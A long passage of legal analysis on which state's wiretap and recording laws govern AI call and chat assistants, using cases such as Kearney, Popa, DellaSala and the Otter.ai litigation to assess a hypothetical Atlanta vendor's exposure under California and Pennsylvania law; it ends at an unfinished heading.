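Courts usually respect a contract's choice of law. Most American courts that limit it use section 187 of the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, an influential summary published by the American Law Institute. The California Supreme Court adopted this test in *Nedlloyd Lines B.V. v. Superior Court* (1992), a dispute between a shipping business, incorporated in Hong Kong but run from California, and investors who had agreed to buy its shares in a contract that chose Hong Kong law.

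If an issue is one that the parties could have settled by writing an explicit term, such as a delivery date, section 187 lets them settle it by choosing a law too. For other issues, the California Supreme Court set out these steps:

1. Ask whether the chosen state has a substantial relationship to the parties or their deal, or whether they had some other reasonable basis for choosing it. If neither is true, the court need not apply the clause.
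2. Ask whether the chosen law conflicts with a fundamental policy of California. If it doesn't, the clause stands.
3. If it does, ask whether California has a "materially greater interest" than the chosen state in the particular issue. If so, California's law applies despite the clause.

The court readily upheld the choice of Hong Kong law because the business was incorporated there and the choice did not conflict with any fundamental California policy. It also applied the clause to a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, a duty of loyalty that goes beyond the contract's own promises. A short governing-law clause can therefore cover more than its wording suggests, though a claim for secret recording is further removed from a contract than the investors' dispute was.

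Companies have a harder time enforcing choice-of-law and forum clauses against consumers. *Nedlloyd* involved businesses with lawyers, and in the earlier California case that approved forum clauses, the court described parties who had negotiated freely. Consumers don't negotiate a chatbot company's terms. In *America Online v. Superior Court* (2001), former subscribers sued in California, saying AOL had kept charging their credit cards after they canceled. AOL's terms called for Virginia law and courts, but a California appeals court refused to send the subscribers there. Virginia's consumer law was weaker and did not let them sue as a class, and the court would not let a form contract remove protections that California's legislature had said consumers could not waive.

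The European Union has a firmer rule for consumers. Under Article 6 of its Rome I Regulation, a company that directs its business to a consumer's country may choose a foreign law in its contract, but that choice cannot remove the mandatory protections of the consumer's home law. A Spanish user would keep Spain's mandatory protections even if the chatbot contract specified Georgia law. In a 2016 case about Amazon's terms, the EU's Court of Justice also held that a choice-of-law clause is unfair if it leads consumers to think that only the chosen law applies. OpenAI has separate terms for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Article 6 covers only consumers, so it would not help a Paris restaurant that bought the Atlanta company's assistant.

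### People who never agreed

A contract binds only the people who make it, with a few exceptions, such as when an agent signs for someone else. If only the person using an AI note-taker in a video meeting has accepted its terms, the company cannot hold the other participants to its choice of law or arbitration clause. People without accounts in the lawsuit over Otter.ai's note-taker are in this position.

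Companies often respond by making the user promise to get everyone's consent. The promise doesn't bind the other people in the meeting, but it can help the company defeat claims that depend on intent. Shopify required its merchants to obtain shoppers' consent, and, as Goldman recounts, the trial judge took this as evidence that Shopify had not meant to listen in unlawfully. That defeated the intent-based claims, whether or not the merchant had asked Briskin for consent. A company can also make its business customers pay for any lawsuit, as OpenAI does in its terms, but this doesn't change the recorded person's rights.

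Terms of service do not bind regulators either. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination laws sued the restaurant chain over the firing of an employee who had agreed to arbitrate any dispute with the company. The Supreme Court held that the agreement did not restrict the agency, which had never signed it. For the same reason, OpenAI cannot use its San Francisco clause to move the Florida attorney general's lawsuit out of Florida.

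### What the Atlanta company could write

So far, the company has contracts only with restaurants. A Georgia clause in those contracts would help it collect unpaid bills, but the people it records have never seen the contracts. Phone callers in particular have no screen on which to accept terms.

The company could ask web chat users to click "I agree" to terms that choose Georgia law. A California court would accept that Georgia, where the company is based, has a substantial relationship to the deal. But it would probably find that the clause offends a fundamental policy, since California makes secret recording a crime and lets victims sue. The court would also compare the two states' interests, much as California courts do under comparative impairment, the method they use when there is no contract. *Kearney* mostly favored California's callers, so the clause would probably fail. A judge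 in Atlanta would have much less reason to reject the clause, so it would help the company more if the company could also keep the case in Georgia.

An arbitration clause with a class waiver would probably protect the company better than the choice of Georgia law. In a class action, the 1,500 Californian conversations recorded each month could cost the company up to $7.5 million, at $5,000 each. The waiver would cover only the web chat users who clicked to accept the terms, so the phone callers could still sue together.

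The company could use the same click to ask the user to agree to the recording. A Californian who agrees gives the consent that California law requires, so the company no longer needs Georgia law to apply to that conversation.

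## Deciding where a recording or interception takes place

When the Atlanta company records people who have not agreed, its simplest defense is that the recording happens on its servers in Virginia, where one party's consent is enough. If a court accepts that, the person on the other end has to show that California's or Pennsylvania's law applies to conduct in Virginia and should prevail over Virginia's law. But if the court decides that the recording happened where that person was, the state is regulating conduct within its own borders. Its statute then applies directly, and the company needs some other defense, such as consent.

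Courts presume that a state's statutes apply only within that state unless the statute shows otherwise. This presumption against extraterritorial application is a rule for reading statutes, separate from the constitutional limits on states. It gives any company accused under a strict law a reason to argue that it acted somewhere else.

A recorded conversation can be tied to several places: the speaker's phone or laptop, the machine that makes the recording, and the office where somebody reads it. Pennsylvania's 1978 wiretap law, WESCA, does not specify which one counts as the place of interception.

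### A browser in Pennsylvania and a server in Virginia

The leading ruling on where website tracking takes place is the Third Circuit's *Popa v. Harriet Carter Gifts Inc* (2022). In 2018 Ashley Popa used her iPhone to look for pet stairs on the website of Harriet Carter Gifts, a Pennsylvania retailer. She typed her email address into a pop-up window, added a set of stairs to her cart, and left without buying it. She later learned that a marketing company, NaviStone, had tracked her visit, and she sued both companies under WESCA.

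The information left her phone in four steps:

1. Popa's browser asked Harriet Carter's server for the web page.
2. The server sent back the page's code, which included instructions for the browser to contact NaviStone's server in Virginia.
3. NaviStone's server replied with code of its own, called OneTag.
4. OneTag put cookies in the browser, which tied her activity to a visitor number. It also made the browser send NaviStone a message whenever she did certain things, such as adding an item to the cart or moving on from a box in a form.

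NaviStone could use these messages to work out which visitors might respond to advertising by mail.

The trial judge ruled for the companies on two grounds, both of which the Third Circuit rejected. He thought that NaviStone was a party to the messages it received and so could not have intercepted them, and that any interception happened in Virginia, where the messages arrived.

Under WESCA, intercepting a message means acquiring its contents with a device. The appeals judges used the dictionary meaning of "acquire", to gain possession, and concluded that an interception happens wherever someone acts to gain possession of the message. They compared NaviStone's code to a phone tap. Police who splice into a phone wire intercept the call at the wire, even if they listen in another state. The judges also relied on a case about a husband who put monitoring software on his wife's computer. The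 software copied her messages to its maker's servers in California, and another federal appeals court held that the interception occurred when the software captured and rerouted them. NaviStone's code did much the same thing inside Popa's browser, so the interception happened there.

In a footnote to the opinion, the judges wrote that if only the server's location counted, a company could avoid a strict state's law by keeping its servers in "a state with weak privacy protections". They called that result absurd because the legislature passed WESCA to protect privacy.

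The judges left open whether an interception can also happen at the receiving end. Federal courts in the region treat a police wiretap as taking place both at the phone and where the officers listen. If the same rule applies to web traffic under WESCA, one interception can happen in two states, and a company that collects data in Pennsylvania could face claims from people who have never been there.

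The Third Circuit did not give Popa a final win, because nothing in the record showed where she was when she visited the site, though both sides seemed to assume she was in Pennsylvania. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide where she was and whether she had consented through the site's privacy policy.

The companies then dropped the argument about place. In March 2025, the same trial judge in the Western District of Pennsylvania ruled for them on consent in *Popa v. Harriet Carter Gifts, Inc*. The site's privacy policy, linked at the bottom of the page, disclosed that outside vendors might collect anonymous information about visits. Popa had never read it, but Pennsylvania's test is whether a reasonable person should have known about the recording, and the judge thought the link was enough.

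Popa appealed again. While that appeal was pending, the Third Circuit held in another case that a shopper who only clicks, searches and fills a cart, without entering anything sensitive, has no concrete injury. In *Popa v. Harriet Carter Gifts, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit therefore threw out the consent ruling and ordered the case back to state court. Seven years after Popa sued, no court had decided where she was when she browsed for the stairs.

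Her case therefore provides a strong argument about place but is a weak precedent. In the 2022 opinion, a federal court predicted how Pennsylvania's Supreme Court would read a Pennsylvania statute, and the state court remains free to read it differently.

### A phone call taped in New York

Pennsylvania courts have protected someone who made a recording in another state. While Karen Larrison was fighting her husband Timothy for custody of their two children, she telephoned his sister in New York from Pennsylvania. The sister taped the call, in which Karen made hostile and obscene remarks. The custody judge listened to the tape and gave Timothy primary custody. Karen appealed, arguing that Pennsylvania law kept illegal recordings out of court.

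In *Larrison v. Larrison* (2000), the Superior Court of Pennsylvania upheld the use of the tape because New York requires only one party's consent, and the sister was a party to the conversation. The court wrote that Pennsylvania's courts have "no power to control the activities that occur within a sister state".

The judges called the dispute a conflict of laws and decided that New York had the greater interest, but they also treated the state border as a limit on what Pennsylvania could regulate at all. In *Popa*, the Third Circuit read the opinion the second way, at least for recorded phone calls, concluding that WESCA does not cover conduct that occurs wholly outside Pennsylvania.

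*Larrison* is not the strongest support for a business, because it concerned evidence in a custody fight, not a claim for damages, and one of the three judges agreed only with the result. The person recording was also a relative who had picked up her own phone. Pennsylvania has more reason to care about a company that records hundreds of its residents every month.

Still, the two cases are consistent if the deciding factor is where the capturing device was. The sister's recorder was in New York, and NaviStone's code ran on Popa's phone.

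Courts can also look at where the injury occurred. Michael Krauss was suing the publishers of the tabloid The Globe for libel in New York when he tried to add a claim under Pennsylvania's wiretap law over a taped call between the two states. The trial court refused because New York courts usually apply the law of the place where the injury occurred (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1995). That approach helped the publishers but would probably hurt the Atlanta company, because people it secretly records can argue that they were harmed at home.

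### The Atlanta company's 800 Pennsylvanian conversations

Some of the 800 conversations are phone calls and others are web chats, and a court could easily treat them differently.

Suppose someone in Pittsburgh calls a restaurant in Atlanta. An AI company's software answers from Virginia and records the call there, while the caller's phone only carries the call. This is close to *Larrison*, except that a computer makes the recording instead of the sister, so the company has a good argument that WESCA does not apply. The argument is weaker if the restaurant is in Philadelphia and forwards its calls to the company. The judges in *Popa* decided that an interception happens where someone reroutes the communication, and a caller's lawyer could argue that the rerouting happened on the restaurant's phone line in Philadelphia.

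The company may not need to win the argument about where the calls were recorded or intercepted, because WESCA has an exception for telephone customer service (text at FindLaw). One party's consent is enough if the business records solely for training, quality control or monitoring, and the business normally has to destroy the recording within a year. The legislature presumably had the training of employees in mind. It is unsettled whether "training" also covers improving an AI model, and whether an AI assistant counts as the "personnel" who may make such recordings.

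For a web chat, the company's code runs in the visitor's browser and sends each typed message to Virginia. Under *Popa*, the interception happens at the browser, so WESCA applies to any chat from Pennsylvania. The company could not avoid the statute by arguing that the visitor was writing to the company's own assistant. The Third Circuit found no general exception in WESCA for a party to the conversation, since one would defeat the rule that all parties must consent.

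The company has a better consent argument for chats than for calls. In *Commonwealth v. Proetto* (2001), a Pennsylvania appeals court held that a man had consented to the recording of messages he sent to a 15-year-old girl and to a detective posing as another. He consented by sending them, the court reasoned, because anyone who uses the internet knows that messages arrive in a form the recipient can save. The court contrasted this with phone calls, where people have no reason to expect a recording. The company could argue that its chat visitors also consented, since they must expect the restaurant to have their messages.

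They may not expect an outside vendor to keep a copy, though. The Western District of Pennsylvania relied on the privacy policy when it ruled against Popa in 2025, and it rejected the broader argument that everyone consents to outside tracking because nearly all websites use it.

What people type may also determine whether they can sue in federal court. Inside Class Actions' *Third Circuit Addresses Standing in Website Wiretapping Claims Again* (2026) describes a May 2026 decision about online retailers that recorded visitors' clicks and typing. Six of the eight plaintiffs could not sue in federal court because a concrete injury requires the software to have captured truly sensitive, identifying information. A visitor who types a card number into the chat would have a better chance of suing there than one who asks about opening hours, though the second visitor could still go to state court.

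### Outsiders who sue a California company

If the speaker's location triggers the protection, people outside a strict state should not be able to use its law merely because the company is based there. The federal court for the Northern District of California reached that conclusion in *DellaSala v. Samba TV, Inc.* on October 30, 2025.

Samba TV, based in San Francisco, makes technology that tracks what people watch. Three residents of North Carolina and Oklahoma sued on behalf of a nationwide class under several laws, including CIPA, alleging that a Samba chip in their Sony televisions had intercepted their viewing data without their consent. CIPA does not cap total damages (Akin, *California Federal Court Limits Reach of California Privacy Laws*, 2025), so a claim under it would have been very valuable to a class of that size.

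The plaintiffs argued that CIPA lets "any person" sue, that Samba is a Californian company, and that much of the conduct occurred in California. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley began with the presumption against extraterritorial application. A California statute covers conduct outside the state only if the legislature clearly expressed that intention or a court can reasonably infer it from the statute's language, purpose, subject or history. California's Supreme Court applied the same presumption to the state's unfair competition law in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011).

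CIPA's opening section, by contrast, declares an aim to protect "the right of privacy of the people of this state". The plaintiffs therefore had to allege conduct in California, but they alleged that the chips had intercepted the data inside televisions in North Carolina and Oklahoma. The company's address was not enough to place the conduct in California, and neither was the complaint's general statement that a substantial part of the events had occurred there. The judge dismissed the claims but let the plaintiffs amend them.

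Some earlier rulings had let outsiders use CIPA:

- In the Northern District of California's *Valentine v. NebuAd, Inc* (2011), the judge refused to dismiss a suit by internet customers against a California advertising company.
- In *Bona Fide Conglomerate v. SourceAmerica* (2016), a federal judge in Southern California let an out-of-state corporation sue a California defendant for recording its employees.
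- In *Doe v. Meta Platforms* (2023), the judge relied partly on Facebook's terms of service, which applied California law to disputes with users.

Judge Corley distinguished the first two because the conduct had occurred in California, and the third because Samba had no such terms. In February 2025, another judge of her court had dismissed CIPA claims on the same ground in *Lineberry v. AddShopper*. All these rulings are by trial judges, who don't have to follow one another.

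*Valentine* is harder to explain away than the other two. Midpage's *Valentine v. NebuAd, Inc*, a case summary, describes how NebuAd tracked people through devices on their internet providers' networks and sent the data to its California headquarters. The court had already dismissed the providers for lack of personal jurisdiction, which suggests that the devices were outside California. If data arriving in California was enough in 2011, Samba's plaintiffs might have done better by alleging that their viewing data had gone there. The disagreement is about whether an interception also takes place where the data is received, a question the Third Circuit left open in *Popa*.

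*Doe* could matter to AI companies such as OpenAI, whose terms also choose California law. A ChatGPT user in Ohio might cite that clause to argue that CIPA applies. OpenAI could answer that its clause governs "these Terms", which is narrower than a clause covering all disputes with users.

If *DellaSala* is right, leaving California does little to reduce a company's risk under CIPA. Its users in other states already could not rely on the act, and Californians would keep whatever protection they had. The ruling also limits the Atlanta company's risk. The 7,700 people a month who talk to its assistant from outside California and Pennsylvania can't sue under CIPA just because the company also serves Californians.

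### Whether an AI vendor is an eavesdropper

The main dispute in recent lawsuits over AI call assistants has been over the vendor's role in the conversation. Section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) forbids listening in on other people's communications, so a party to a conversation does not violate it by hearing what the other party says. Section 632 forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and it applies to the parties too.

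Vendors argue that they are not eavesdroppers under section 631 because they are only a tool of the business that hired them, like a tape recorder used by a restaurant. Under the "extension" test, a vendor that merely acts for the business shares its position as a party, and a vendor is an outsider only if it uses the conversations for its own purposes. Under the "capability" test, a vendor is an outsider if it could use them that way, whether or not it does.

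The facts of *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* are close to the Atlanta company's situation. Eliza Taylor, a Californian, phoned a California branch of Domino's to order pizza. She thought she was speaking to an employee, but the call went through the servers of ConverseNow, which supplies restaurants with AI assistants. She alleged that the company recorded her name, address and card details. On August 11, 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss her claims, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The judge adopted the capability test and cited ConverseNow's website, where the company said its "self-learning system" improved by processing millions of live conversations. The judge also rejected the argument that nobody expects a pizza order to be private, because the order included card details.

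*Ambriz v. Google* (February 2025) tested the same idea on Google, whose AI software helps run other companies' customer service lines. Google's terms promised not to train its models on the calls without the business customer's permission. The judge still let the CIPA claim continue because Google was capable of using the data. In *Valencia v. Invoca*, decided in San Diego on November 17, 2025, the plaintiff accused a call analytics vendor of feeding customers' calls into an AI system that produced searchable transcripts and reports for the business. The judge also chose the capability test (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*).

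The choice of test made little difference in *Taylor* or *Valencia*, because both plaintiffs alleged that the vendor actually used the conversations for its own purposes. It matters most when the vendor has promised not to do this, as Google did in *Ambriz*.

The text of section 631 gives reasonable support to the capability test. The section forbids reading a message without consent and separately forbids using what one has learned, so requiring use for both would make the first ban nearly pointless. The objection is that almost any company that stores data can technically use it. Under the test, a restaurant that buys its own recorder is safe under section 631, while one that rents the same service online exposes the vendor to a lawsuit, even if the vendor never looks at the recordings.

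Allegations about what an AI tool could do may also not be enough to sue in federal court. In *Thele v. Google* (2026), a suit over Google's Gemini features, a California federal judge found that such claims did not amount to a concrete injury without facts showing that Google had accessed or used the plaintiffs' data. This account relies on a summary by Cahoy, a lawyer who defends companies in such class actions.

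Location was almost never at issue in these cases. Taylor and the Domino's branch were both in California, so ConverseNow had little to argue based on where its servers were. The dispute in *Ambriz* and *Valencia* was about what the vendors could do with the calls. Vendors may also avoid raising location because *Kearney* mostly favored Californians recorded from another state.

Place was irrelevant in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* for a different reason. The plaintiff relied only on the federal Wiretap Act, which is the same in every state. She had called a dentist's office that used a RingCentral phone service, which transcribed and analyzed calls with AI. On January 13, 2026, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed the claim. The act exempts a communications provider that intercepts calls in the ordinary course of its business, and the judge considered the AI analysis central to what RingCentral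 sells. Cahoy notes that the judge treated using call data to refine RingCentral's AI as at least incidental to the service. That is nearly the reverse of *Taylor*, where the vendor's use of calls to improve its product made it look like an eavesdropper.

*Lisota* would not protect the Atlanta company from the stricter states' laws. Federal law sets a minimum, and states may give more protection, as California and Pennsylvania do.

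### AI note-takers

An AI note-taker may record meeting participants in several states, usually after only one of them has chosen to use it. The best-known case, *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*, combines four lawsuits. The plaintiffs allege that Otter's assistant automatically joins video meetings, sends the audio to the company's servers, creates voiceprints that identify speakers, and helps train Otter's models (ZwillGen, *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit*, 2026). Otter answered that it merely serves whoever switched the assistant on.

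In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter continue under CIPA, the federal Wiretap Act and Illinois's biometric privacy law, without deciding whether the allegations were true. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower ones but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs could argue that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper because they had plausibly alleged that it kept conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing AI models.

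Otter can't easily present itself as an outsider to California. The first complaint, *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), alleges that the company is headquartered in Mountain View and that a substantial part of the events occurred in the same district. Participants from other states may still face the objection from *DellaSala* that a headquarters and a general statement about events are not enough. They would have a stronger argument if they showed that the recording was made in California, or at least that the servers that received it were there.

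The complaint in *Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in San Francisco on July 30, 2026, makes the question of place harder. Granola, another note-taker, captures sound from its user's own computer instead of sending a visible bot into the meeting, and its website advertised that "Other people in the room won't know it's there". The company says it does not save the audio, but it does make a transcript, and by default it uses anonymized data from its free and business plans to improve its models. The complaint seeks a nationwide class and a smaller group of Californians.

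Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) identifies a problem with the named plaintiff being from Florida. The federal claim may fail because federal law accepts the consent of one party, here the Granola user. An exception covers people who record for a criminal or wrongful purpose, but the Ninth Circuit has required a purpose beyond the recording itself. Without the federal claim, a Floridian would be relying on California statutes. Florida has its own all-party consent law, but the complaint includes no claim under it.

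Granola also complicates the result in *Popa* and *DellaSala*, where the intercepting device belonged to the person who complained. If a Granola user in Texas has a video call with someone in Los Angeles, the software captures the Californian's words on a computer in Texas. A test based on the device's location would place the interception in Texas, much as *Larrison* placed the taping in New York. The Californian would then need a court to apply CIPA to conduct in Texas, the kind of problem *Kearney* addresses.

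### What CIPA still covers

Two developments in 2026 narrowed CIPA regardless of where a recording or interception took place. One is a ruling about Papa Johns, a pizza chain that has been a defendant in several of these cases. Its customers complained that a call center run by the outsourcing company Cognizant recorded them without consent, and sued under section 632.7, which covers calls between cell phones, cordless phones and landlines. In June, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled for the companies because the section requires one of those devices at each end of the call and Cognizant used internet telephony. The plaintiffs objected that this opened a loophole, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones* (2026). The judge answered that the legislature had dealt with internet calls elsewhere and could have included them in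 this section.

An AI assistant that answers over the internet would fall within the same loophole wherever its servers were. If other judges agree, callers would have to rely on section 632 and show that their conversations were confidential. Taylor's card details were enough to get past a motion to dismiss, but a caller who only books a table might find that harder.

The other development is SB 690, a bill that businesses had hoped would free routine website practices from CIPA lawsuits. It stalled in 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much narrower version on September 30, 2026. The law ends private lawsuits over website "pen registers", leaving enforcement to the state's attorney general. A pen register was originally a device that logged the numbers dialed from a phone without capturing the conversation, but plaintiffs had applied the term to website software that collects visitors'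 technical details. Before the signing, Cahoy wrote that the bill could affect many pending suits filed since January 1, 2025.

The law firm Duane Morris, in *Pixel Tracking Lawsuits Under CIPA Restricted by Passage of California SB 690*, warned that the bill would not end CIPA litigation over online tracking. The bill offers even less protection to a business that records what people say. Californians can still sue the Atlanta company under sections 631 and 632.

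## Resolving a clash between two states' laws: governmental interest analysis

When a Californian sues the Atlanta company for recording a call, the company can argue that Georgia's law also covers the call and allows the recording. If the judge agrees that both laws cover it, he or she has to pick one. California's courts do this by governmental interest analysis, in which they consider what purpose each state's law serves and whether that purpose is at stake in the case.

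In governmental interest analysis, a state has an interest in a case only if applying its law to the facts would serve that law's purpose. A state with some other connection to the case, such as being where two cars collided, may have no interest in it.

### The three steps

The Supreme Court of California set out the method in *Kearney*:

1. Compare the states' laws on the particular issue. If they are the same, the court has nothing to choose.
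2. If they differ, ask whether each state has an interest in applying its own law to the case. If only one does, this is a false conflict, and the court applies that state's law.
3. If both do, this is a true conflict. Ask which state's interest would suffer more if the court set its law aside, and apply that state's law. This step is comparative impairment.

*Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974) was a false conflict, because only California had an interest in applying its law. A resident of Mexico died in a road accident in California, and the surviving relatives, who also lived in Mexico, sued the Californian drivers. Mexico limited damages for a death to 24,334 pesos, while California had no limit. The court reasoned that such a limit is meant to protect local defendants from ruinous claims, and none of these defendants lived in Mexico. Mexico also had no reason to want its own residents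 to receive less. The family could therefore recover in full.

*Bernhard v. Harrah's Club* (1976) involved a true conflict. A drunk driver injured a Californian in California after a Nevada casino had allegedly kept serving the driver alcohol. California let the victim sue the seller. Nevada made it a crime to serve a drunk customer but did not let victims sue the seller. Nevada wanted to protect its tavern owners from these suits, and California wanted to protect people on its roads, so each state had an interest in applying its own law.

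The court chose California's law. Harrah's had advertised for customers in California, knowing they would drive home on Californian roads, and California could not protect its roads if its law did not reach taverns just over the border. Nevada's interests suffered less, because the ruling covered only taverns that actively sought Californian customers. Those taverns could insure against the extra liability, which the court called "a foreseeable and coverable business expense". The court did not decide whether California's law would also apply to a tavern that had not advertised there.

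*Hurtado* also refined the analysis in a way that later mattered in *Kearney*. A law may serve several purposes, such as compensating victims, deterring bad conduct and protecting defendants from excessive claims, and the court said that judges should ask separately which state has an interest in each. One state's law can therefore govern part of a dispute while another's governs the rest.

### Brainerd Currie and the change California made

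Brainerd Currie, an American law professor, developed the method in essays of the late 1950s and early 1960s. Courts at the time mostly followed fixed rules, such as applying the law of the place where an injury happened. Currie objected that these rules often led courts to apply a state's law even when doing so did nothing to advance that state's policy. He proposed that judges decide whether a law applies by looking at its purpose, much as they do when they interpret any statute. Under this approach, many apparent conflicts turn out to be false.

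Currie argued that in a true conflict, a court should apply its own state's law. He thought judges had neither the means nor the authority to rank the interests of different states, and that Congress should do it if anyone did. He later added that a judge should first check whether a more restrained reading of one state's policy would remove the conflict.

The problem with Currie's answer is that the outcome depends on which court hears the case. If an Atlanta office secretly recorded a Californian, the Californian would win in San Francisco but lose in Atlanta.

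William Baxter, a Stanford law professor, proposed comparative impairment as an alternative in 1963, and California adopted it in *Bernhard*. In principle, a Georgia judge who used it would reach the same answer as a California judge. The *Bernhard* court also replied to Currie's worry about ranking states. It said that judges using the method decide how far each state's policy should extend, not which state has the wiser law, so that both states achieve as much of their purpose as possible.

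Measuring how badly a policy would suffer involves some judgment of how much it matters, so judges may not be able to keep the two questions separate. The method does not always lead to California's law, however, since the same court chose Louisiana's law over California's two years later in *Offshore Rental*.

### The recorded calls in *Kearney*

Kelly Kearney and Mark Levy worked in California for a telecommunications company that WorldCom bought in 1996. According to their complaint, they could use their WorldCom stock options only through the brokerage Salomon Smith Barney, and both had accounts with its Atlanta office. They later accused their brokers there of fraud, and during that dispute they apparently learned that the office had taped many calls with California clients without telling them. They sued on behalf of all the office's California clients for damages and an order to stop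 the recording. Kearney settled before the California Supreme Court ruled, and Levy continued the case.

The trial judge dismissed the suit at the outset, and the Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in 2004. The court agreed that both states had an interest but thought Georgia's was greater. Georgia would not want its people penalized for recordings it allowed, or other states to outlaw a financial office in Atlanta routinely recording its clients. Such offices record calls for the "perfectly understandable purpose" of protecting themselves from clients who later dispute their instructions.

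The Court of Appeal also noted that forty jurisdictions, including the federal government, required one party's consent to record a call, while about a dozen states required everyone's. The judges reasoned that if Californians could sue, the minority's rule would override the majority's on every call between the two groups, and they thought such a sweeping result should come from Congress. In their view, allowing the suit would "bless a legalistic 'gotcha'", in which a business follows its own state's law and then faces a lawsuit in the client's state. Their position also had support from federal judges in Texas and Massachusetts, who had ruled for the people making the recordings, though one Florida decision went the other way.

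The Supreme Court of California unanimously disagreed with most of this in 2006. It first had to decide whether California's law covered the calls, since Salomon argued that the state was trying to regulate conduct in Georgia. Section 632 of CIPA doesn't mention calls that cross state lines, but the court concluded that it covers them. It relied on the act's stated purpose of protecting Californians' privacy and on the neighboring section 631, which expressly covers messages sent from or received in the state. It compared someone who secretly records a Californian from Atlanta to someone in Nevada who shoots a person in California, because both have effectively acted in California.

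The clients argued that this was a false conflict because Georgia's law protects the privacy of Georgians, and nobody had invaded a Georgian's privacy. The court rejected this argument, which would have won them the whole case. It held that Georgia's law also governs what people in Georgia may do, and that Georgia has a legitimate interest in protecting those who reasonably rely on it. Both states therefore had an interest in applying their own law.

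### Why California's interest would suffer more

The court had good evidence that all-party consent was central to CIPA. Jesse Unruh, the speaker of the state assembly and the act's main author, had listed it first among the major changes when he presented the bill to a senate committee in 1967. Judges had since enforced the rule repeatedly, and the legislature had extended the act to cordless and mobile phones.

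Many companies that served Californians had their headquarters or telephone staff in other states, and outsourcing was increasing the number. If all of them could secretly record their California customers, Californians would lose much of the act's protection. Jurisdictional arbitrage creates the same problem, although nobody accused Salomon of putting its brokers in Atlanta to escape California's law.

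The court was also concerned about local competitors. A company with secret recordings can produce the ones that help it in a dispute and either keep quiet about the rest or quickly destroy the rest. If out-of-state companies could do this while California companies legally could not, the law would penalize businesses for being in California.

Georgia would lose much less if California's law applied. Georgia allows a party to a call to record it secretly but doesn't require it, so a company can obey both states' laws. California's law would affect only calls with people in California, and the court thought an office could identify them by caller ID or by asking. Most importantly, a company can still record if it tells callers at the start of the call. A caller who has heard the notice no longer reasonably expects the call to be unrecorded, so recording it does not violate section 632.

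The main answer to the Court of Appeal is that Salomon can still record calls if it notifies its clients. A recording the client knows about proves the client's instructions just as well as a secret one. Salomon loses only the ability to record clients secretly, which the court considered a minor loss for Georgia.

Two of the court's other points carry less weight by themselves. Almost any company can obey both a permissive law and a strict one by following the strict one, so that point would favor the stricter state nearly every time. The ability to identify Californian calls matters more, but it would not support the court's conclusion much if the strict rule were very expensive to follow on those calls. That conclusion depends mostly on the low cost of giving notice.

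The Court of Appeal was right that the minority's rule would prevail on calls between the two groups of states. The Supreme Court noted the same division among the states but did not weigh it in its comparison. Under comparative impairment, the number of other states that share Georgia's rule is weak evidence of how much Georgia loses. That number would be more relevant to Currie's view that Congress should settle such clashes, and Congress had left the states free to protect privacy more strictly than federal law does.

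### An order for the future but no damages for the past

The court let the clients seek an order requiring Salomon to follow California's law from then on. But it applied Georgia's law to their claims for money over past recordings, and did not let them recover any.

The refusal follows from the method, because Georgia had an interest in protecting people who had acted there on the reasonable belief that its law covered them. Before 2006, that belief was reasonable because the few courts that had considered interstate recordings disagreed. The court conceded that Salomon might have foreseen the result. In 1998 the brokers' association had told its members that the question was open and that the best practice was to tell customers about the recording. But that advice also confirmed that the law was unsettled.

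The court thought California would lose little by giving up damages for this period, because the harm from a secretly recorded call is hard to value in money and damages cannot deter what a company has already done. The second reason is weak, because it would apply to damages in any lawsuit, and the prospect of paying damages later does deter wrongdoing. The reason makes sense only alongside the earlier uncertainty about the law, since a company that reasonably thinks it is obeying the law will probably not be deterred by a penalty it doesn't expect.

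So California law governed the clients' request for an injunction, while Georgia law barred their monetary claim over the same practice. This built on the approach in *Hurtado*, under which courts consider a law's different purposes separately.

### What a company gains by moving now

The court warned that this relief would not be available again. It wrote that out-of-state companies doing business in California "now are on notice" that California law governs their recording of calls with people there, and that they may face every civil penalty it provides. A company that moves its call center from Los Angeles to Atlanta today can still create a true conflict by bringing Georgia's law into the case, but it would probably lose and owe damages.

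The court in *Kearney* did not decide how the comparison would come out if a private person outside California recorded a single personal call, or if a business had specific grounds to suspect a caller of a crime. Neither situation would cover a company whose software records everyone. The court also did not decide whether a prosecutor could bring criminal charges over an out-of-state recording, which it thought raised different questions.

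A small company might have a better argument about the phrase "do business in California". Salomon had many offices and extensive business in the state, and the casino in *Bernhard* had advertised to Californians. If the Atlanta company served only restaurants in Georgia, and the occasional Californian phoned ahead for a table, it could argue that it never sought California's business. The court's main reasoning would still apply to those callers, since California has as much interest in protecting their privacy as any other resident's. But the court was worried about large businesses handling their California customers from elsewhere, and a company like this one is further from that problem.

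Courts may also excuse companies from damages under other laws. Suppose California passes a new rule on AI, Georgia has a milder one, and no court has decided which applies to a company in Atlanta. The company could argue that it was reasonably uncertain, as Salomon was, and should owe nothing for the period before the first ruling. *Kearney* would make the argument harder, since under it companies ordinarily have to learn and follow the law of each state where they choose to do business. If judges accept the argument anyway, the first companies to try arbitrage against a new law face the least risk, apart from the cost of the lawsuit and a possible order to stop.

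A lenient state could also strengthen its interest by requiring conduct instead of only permitting it, because California's method gives more weight to a duty than to the permission companies usually rely on. If Georgia required companies to keep unannounced recordings, for example to catch fraud, a company could no longer obey both states' laws, and Georgia would lose much more if a court ignored its rule.

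### What the recordings could cost the Atlanta company

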